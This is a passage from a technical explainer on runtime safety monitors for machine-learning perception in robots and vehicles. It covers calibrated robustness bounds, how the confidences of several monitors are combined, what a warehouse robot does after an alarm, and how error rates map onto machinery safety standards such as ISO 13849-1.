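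One calibration is enough because taking a minimum or maximum can't amplify an error. Suppose the estimates for two statements are 0.4 and 0.9, and neither is more than 0.3 too high. The true values are then at least 0.1 and 0.6, so a rule that requires both statements has a robustness of at least 0.1, and a rule that requires either one has at least 0.6. The same limit of 0.3 applies to a rule that joins twenty statements. Hoxha and colleagues prove that no smaller set of predicted values could support all these rules, provided that the monitor combines the values in ways that preserve order and don't amplify errors.

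A second version estimates only current values, such as distance, and builds up the history itself. This is easier for the network to learn. In a simulated crossroads with pedestrians, it gave tighter limits than the first version for rules about short periods, but the first version's limits were up to four times tighter for long periods. Both versions reached their target coverage on real driving data from Waymo.

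Hoxha and colleagues distinguish between a guarantee for every moment of an episode and one for a single random moment. The random-moment guarantee has the same weakness as the per-frame guarantee, so a robot near people should use the whole-episode one. Both cover only the past. Engineers can partly make up for this by choosing a statement that includes the braking distance, such as that the distance minus the current braking distance has been at least one metre.

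### Combining several monitors

The warehouse robot may have one monitor for its camera and another for its speech system. Suppose they give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 that their models are currently reliable. If these figures are correct, the probability that both models are reliable is at most 0.8, the smaller of the two. Adding the error levels again gives the lower limit, 1 − (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.7. The product, 0.72, is correct only if the reliability of one model is independent of the reliability of the other. The average, 0.85, can't be correct because it is above the upper limit.

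In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) studied systems proved safe under explicit assumptions. A monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it still holds, and a formula combines the estimates. For two monitors, Ruchkin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected calibration error of the product. The proof assumes that the two assumptions hold independently of each other, given the value of the product. If each monitor is off by at most 0.05 and has a variance of 0.04, the bound is about 0.14. For the average, the bound is never below 0.5, which is too loose to be useful.

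They tested the combinations on a simulated car that must gather speed to climb a hill and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and has a fin that sometimes gets stuck. The table gives the results for predicting safety. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe moment receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Monitor | AUC, car | Calibration error, car | AUC, vehicle | Calibration error, vehicle |
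|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The product did well without data on how the two monitors behave together, which logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate require. But its confidence was off by 11 to 13 percentage points on average, and was up to 18 points too high in its worst range. Confidence this inaccurate can help rank situations by danger but can't support a claim about a 1% error rate. Recalibrating the monitors to be more cautious solved this problem for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car.

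Arshadizadeh and colleagues combine more kinds of information in a Bayesian network, a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables it is connected to. Their simulated road vehicles drive in a convoy and read speed-limit signs. The network takes as input the sign, SafeML's assessment of the image, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensors. It outputs probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

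The SafeML verdict had the most influence on the result. At normal speed and distance, a flagged image raised the probability of a critical failure from 4% to 54% and lowered that of full safety from 42% to 2%. Without SafeML, the network could rate a speeding convoy as safe if the classifier misread the sign. In two of the eight flagged cases, however, the classifier had read the sign correctly. The results come from a few selected cases and don't show how often a convoy in each state would have an accident.

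The region-based limits of Geng and colleagues come with a guarantee for a whole run, but using them to prove a run safe requires known equations of motion. The combined confidences of Ruchkin and colleagues and the Bayesian network have no such guarantee. The Bayesian network is the easiest to extend with new information, but its output is only as reliable as the probabilities engineers put into it.

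None of the systems in these experiments monitors a camera and a microphone together. In principle, the worst-score method could cover both. Engineers would divide each model's worst error in a run by a typical error for that model, fixed beforehand, and use the larger result as the run's score. One threshold would then apply to both models, without splitting the error level between them. However, the engineers would need recordings of complete runs in which people both cross the robot's path and give it commands.

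### What the robot does after an alarm

An alarm prevents an accident only if the robot's response makes the situation safer. In the convoy system, the responses range from closer monitoring to deceleration, hard braking and a simpler form of cruise control that doesn't rely on the signs. For the warehouse robot, they could look like this:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The command set contains two bays | Ask a yes-or-no question |
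| The command set contains "stop" | Halt |
| The predicted distance is too small | Slow down and predict again |
| The images differ from the reference set | Continue slowly and ask an engineer to check |
| The camera image is black | Halt and call for help |

Slowing down is often the best first response because it shortens the stopping distance. A robot with a reaction time of half a second and a braking deceleration of 1 metre per second squared needs about 1.9 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second, but only 0.2 metres from 0.3 metres per second. To stop one metre short of a person who stands still, it has to start reacting 2.9 metres away at the higher speed and 1.2 metres away at the lower speed. A large error in the distance estimate is therefore less dangerous at low speed. Slowing down also does little harm if the alarm was false.

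Stopping isn't always safe. An F-16 can't stop in mid-air and has to climb instead. A vehicle that brakes hard in a convoy can be hit by the one behind it. In the warehouse, a robot that brakes sharply with a raised pallet can drop it, and one that halts behind a blind corner may be hit by a forklift. A robot that has pinned someone against a rack has to back away, because halting keeps the person trapped.

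The engineers therefore need to decide where and how the robot may stop, and can write this as another rule in STL. For example, within ten seconds of an alarm, the robot must have stopped outside the marked escape routes and lowered its forks. They also need to test the rule under the conditions that cause alarms. If the lamps have failed, the robot can't rely on its camera to find the escape routes and has to use its map or a laser sensor.

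### Error levels and safety standards

Machinery standards express reliability per hour, whereas the error level α is a share of frames, commands or runs. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, grades them by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires performance level d for detecting people, which corresponds to between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million.

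At 30 frames per second, α = 0.01 allows 1,080 wrong frames an hour. Most of these are harmless because nobody is near, so it is better to count dangerous encounters. Suppose a person steps in front of the robot ten times an hour, and the robot hits them if the detector fails. If α is the share of these encounters in which the detector fails, α = 0.1 means one accident an hour and α = 0.01 means one every ten hours. To keep accidents below one per million hours, the detector must fail in fewer than one in ten million encounters, and conformal calibration at that level would need about ten million recorded encounters.

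Counting accidents directly is no easier. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one accident per million hours, a fleet would have to drive for about three million hours without an accident. A single robot would need more than 340 years of continuous driving to do this.

Even this comparison is inexact, because the hourly figure in ISO 13849-1 describes faults in the control system, such as a defective component, and a detector that misses a worker in the dark may have no fault. Standards for protective sensors cover detection ability separately. For example, a manufacturer of safety laser scanners has to show that they detect test objects of a specified size and reflectivity.

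A neural network has no equivalent test object, because its errors depend on clothing, posture, light and background. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) gives guidance on the use of AI in safety functions but sets no binding requirements. It distinguishes AI technology that can meet the existing safety standards, technology that needs additional evidence, and technology for which no adequate evidence is yet known. The additional evidence can include documented training data, tests, an analysis of failures and supervision by conventional software or hardware. A conformal guarantee could be part of it, along with proof that the calibration data match the place of use, but the technical report gives no value of α that would make a detector acceptable. Arshadizadeh and colleagues note that a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, DIN SPEC 92005, cites SafeML, which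 gives the method some recognition but doesn't make it sufficient evidence for a safety function.

A common solution is to protect people with a certified laser scanner, which stops the robot when anything comes too close, and to use the camera to slow the robot earlier. If the camera's detector misses a worker in the aisle, the robot brakes later and harder but still stops. However, many of these scanners cover only a flat plane near the floor and can't detect a worker who leans out from a rack above it, so the robot still depends on its camera in that case.
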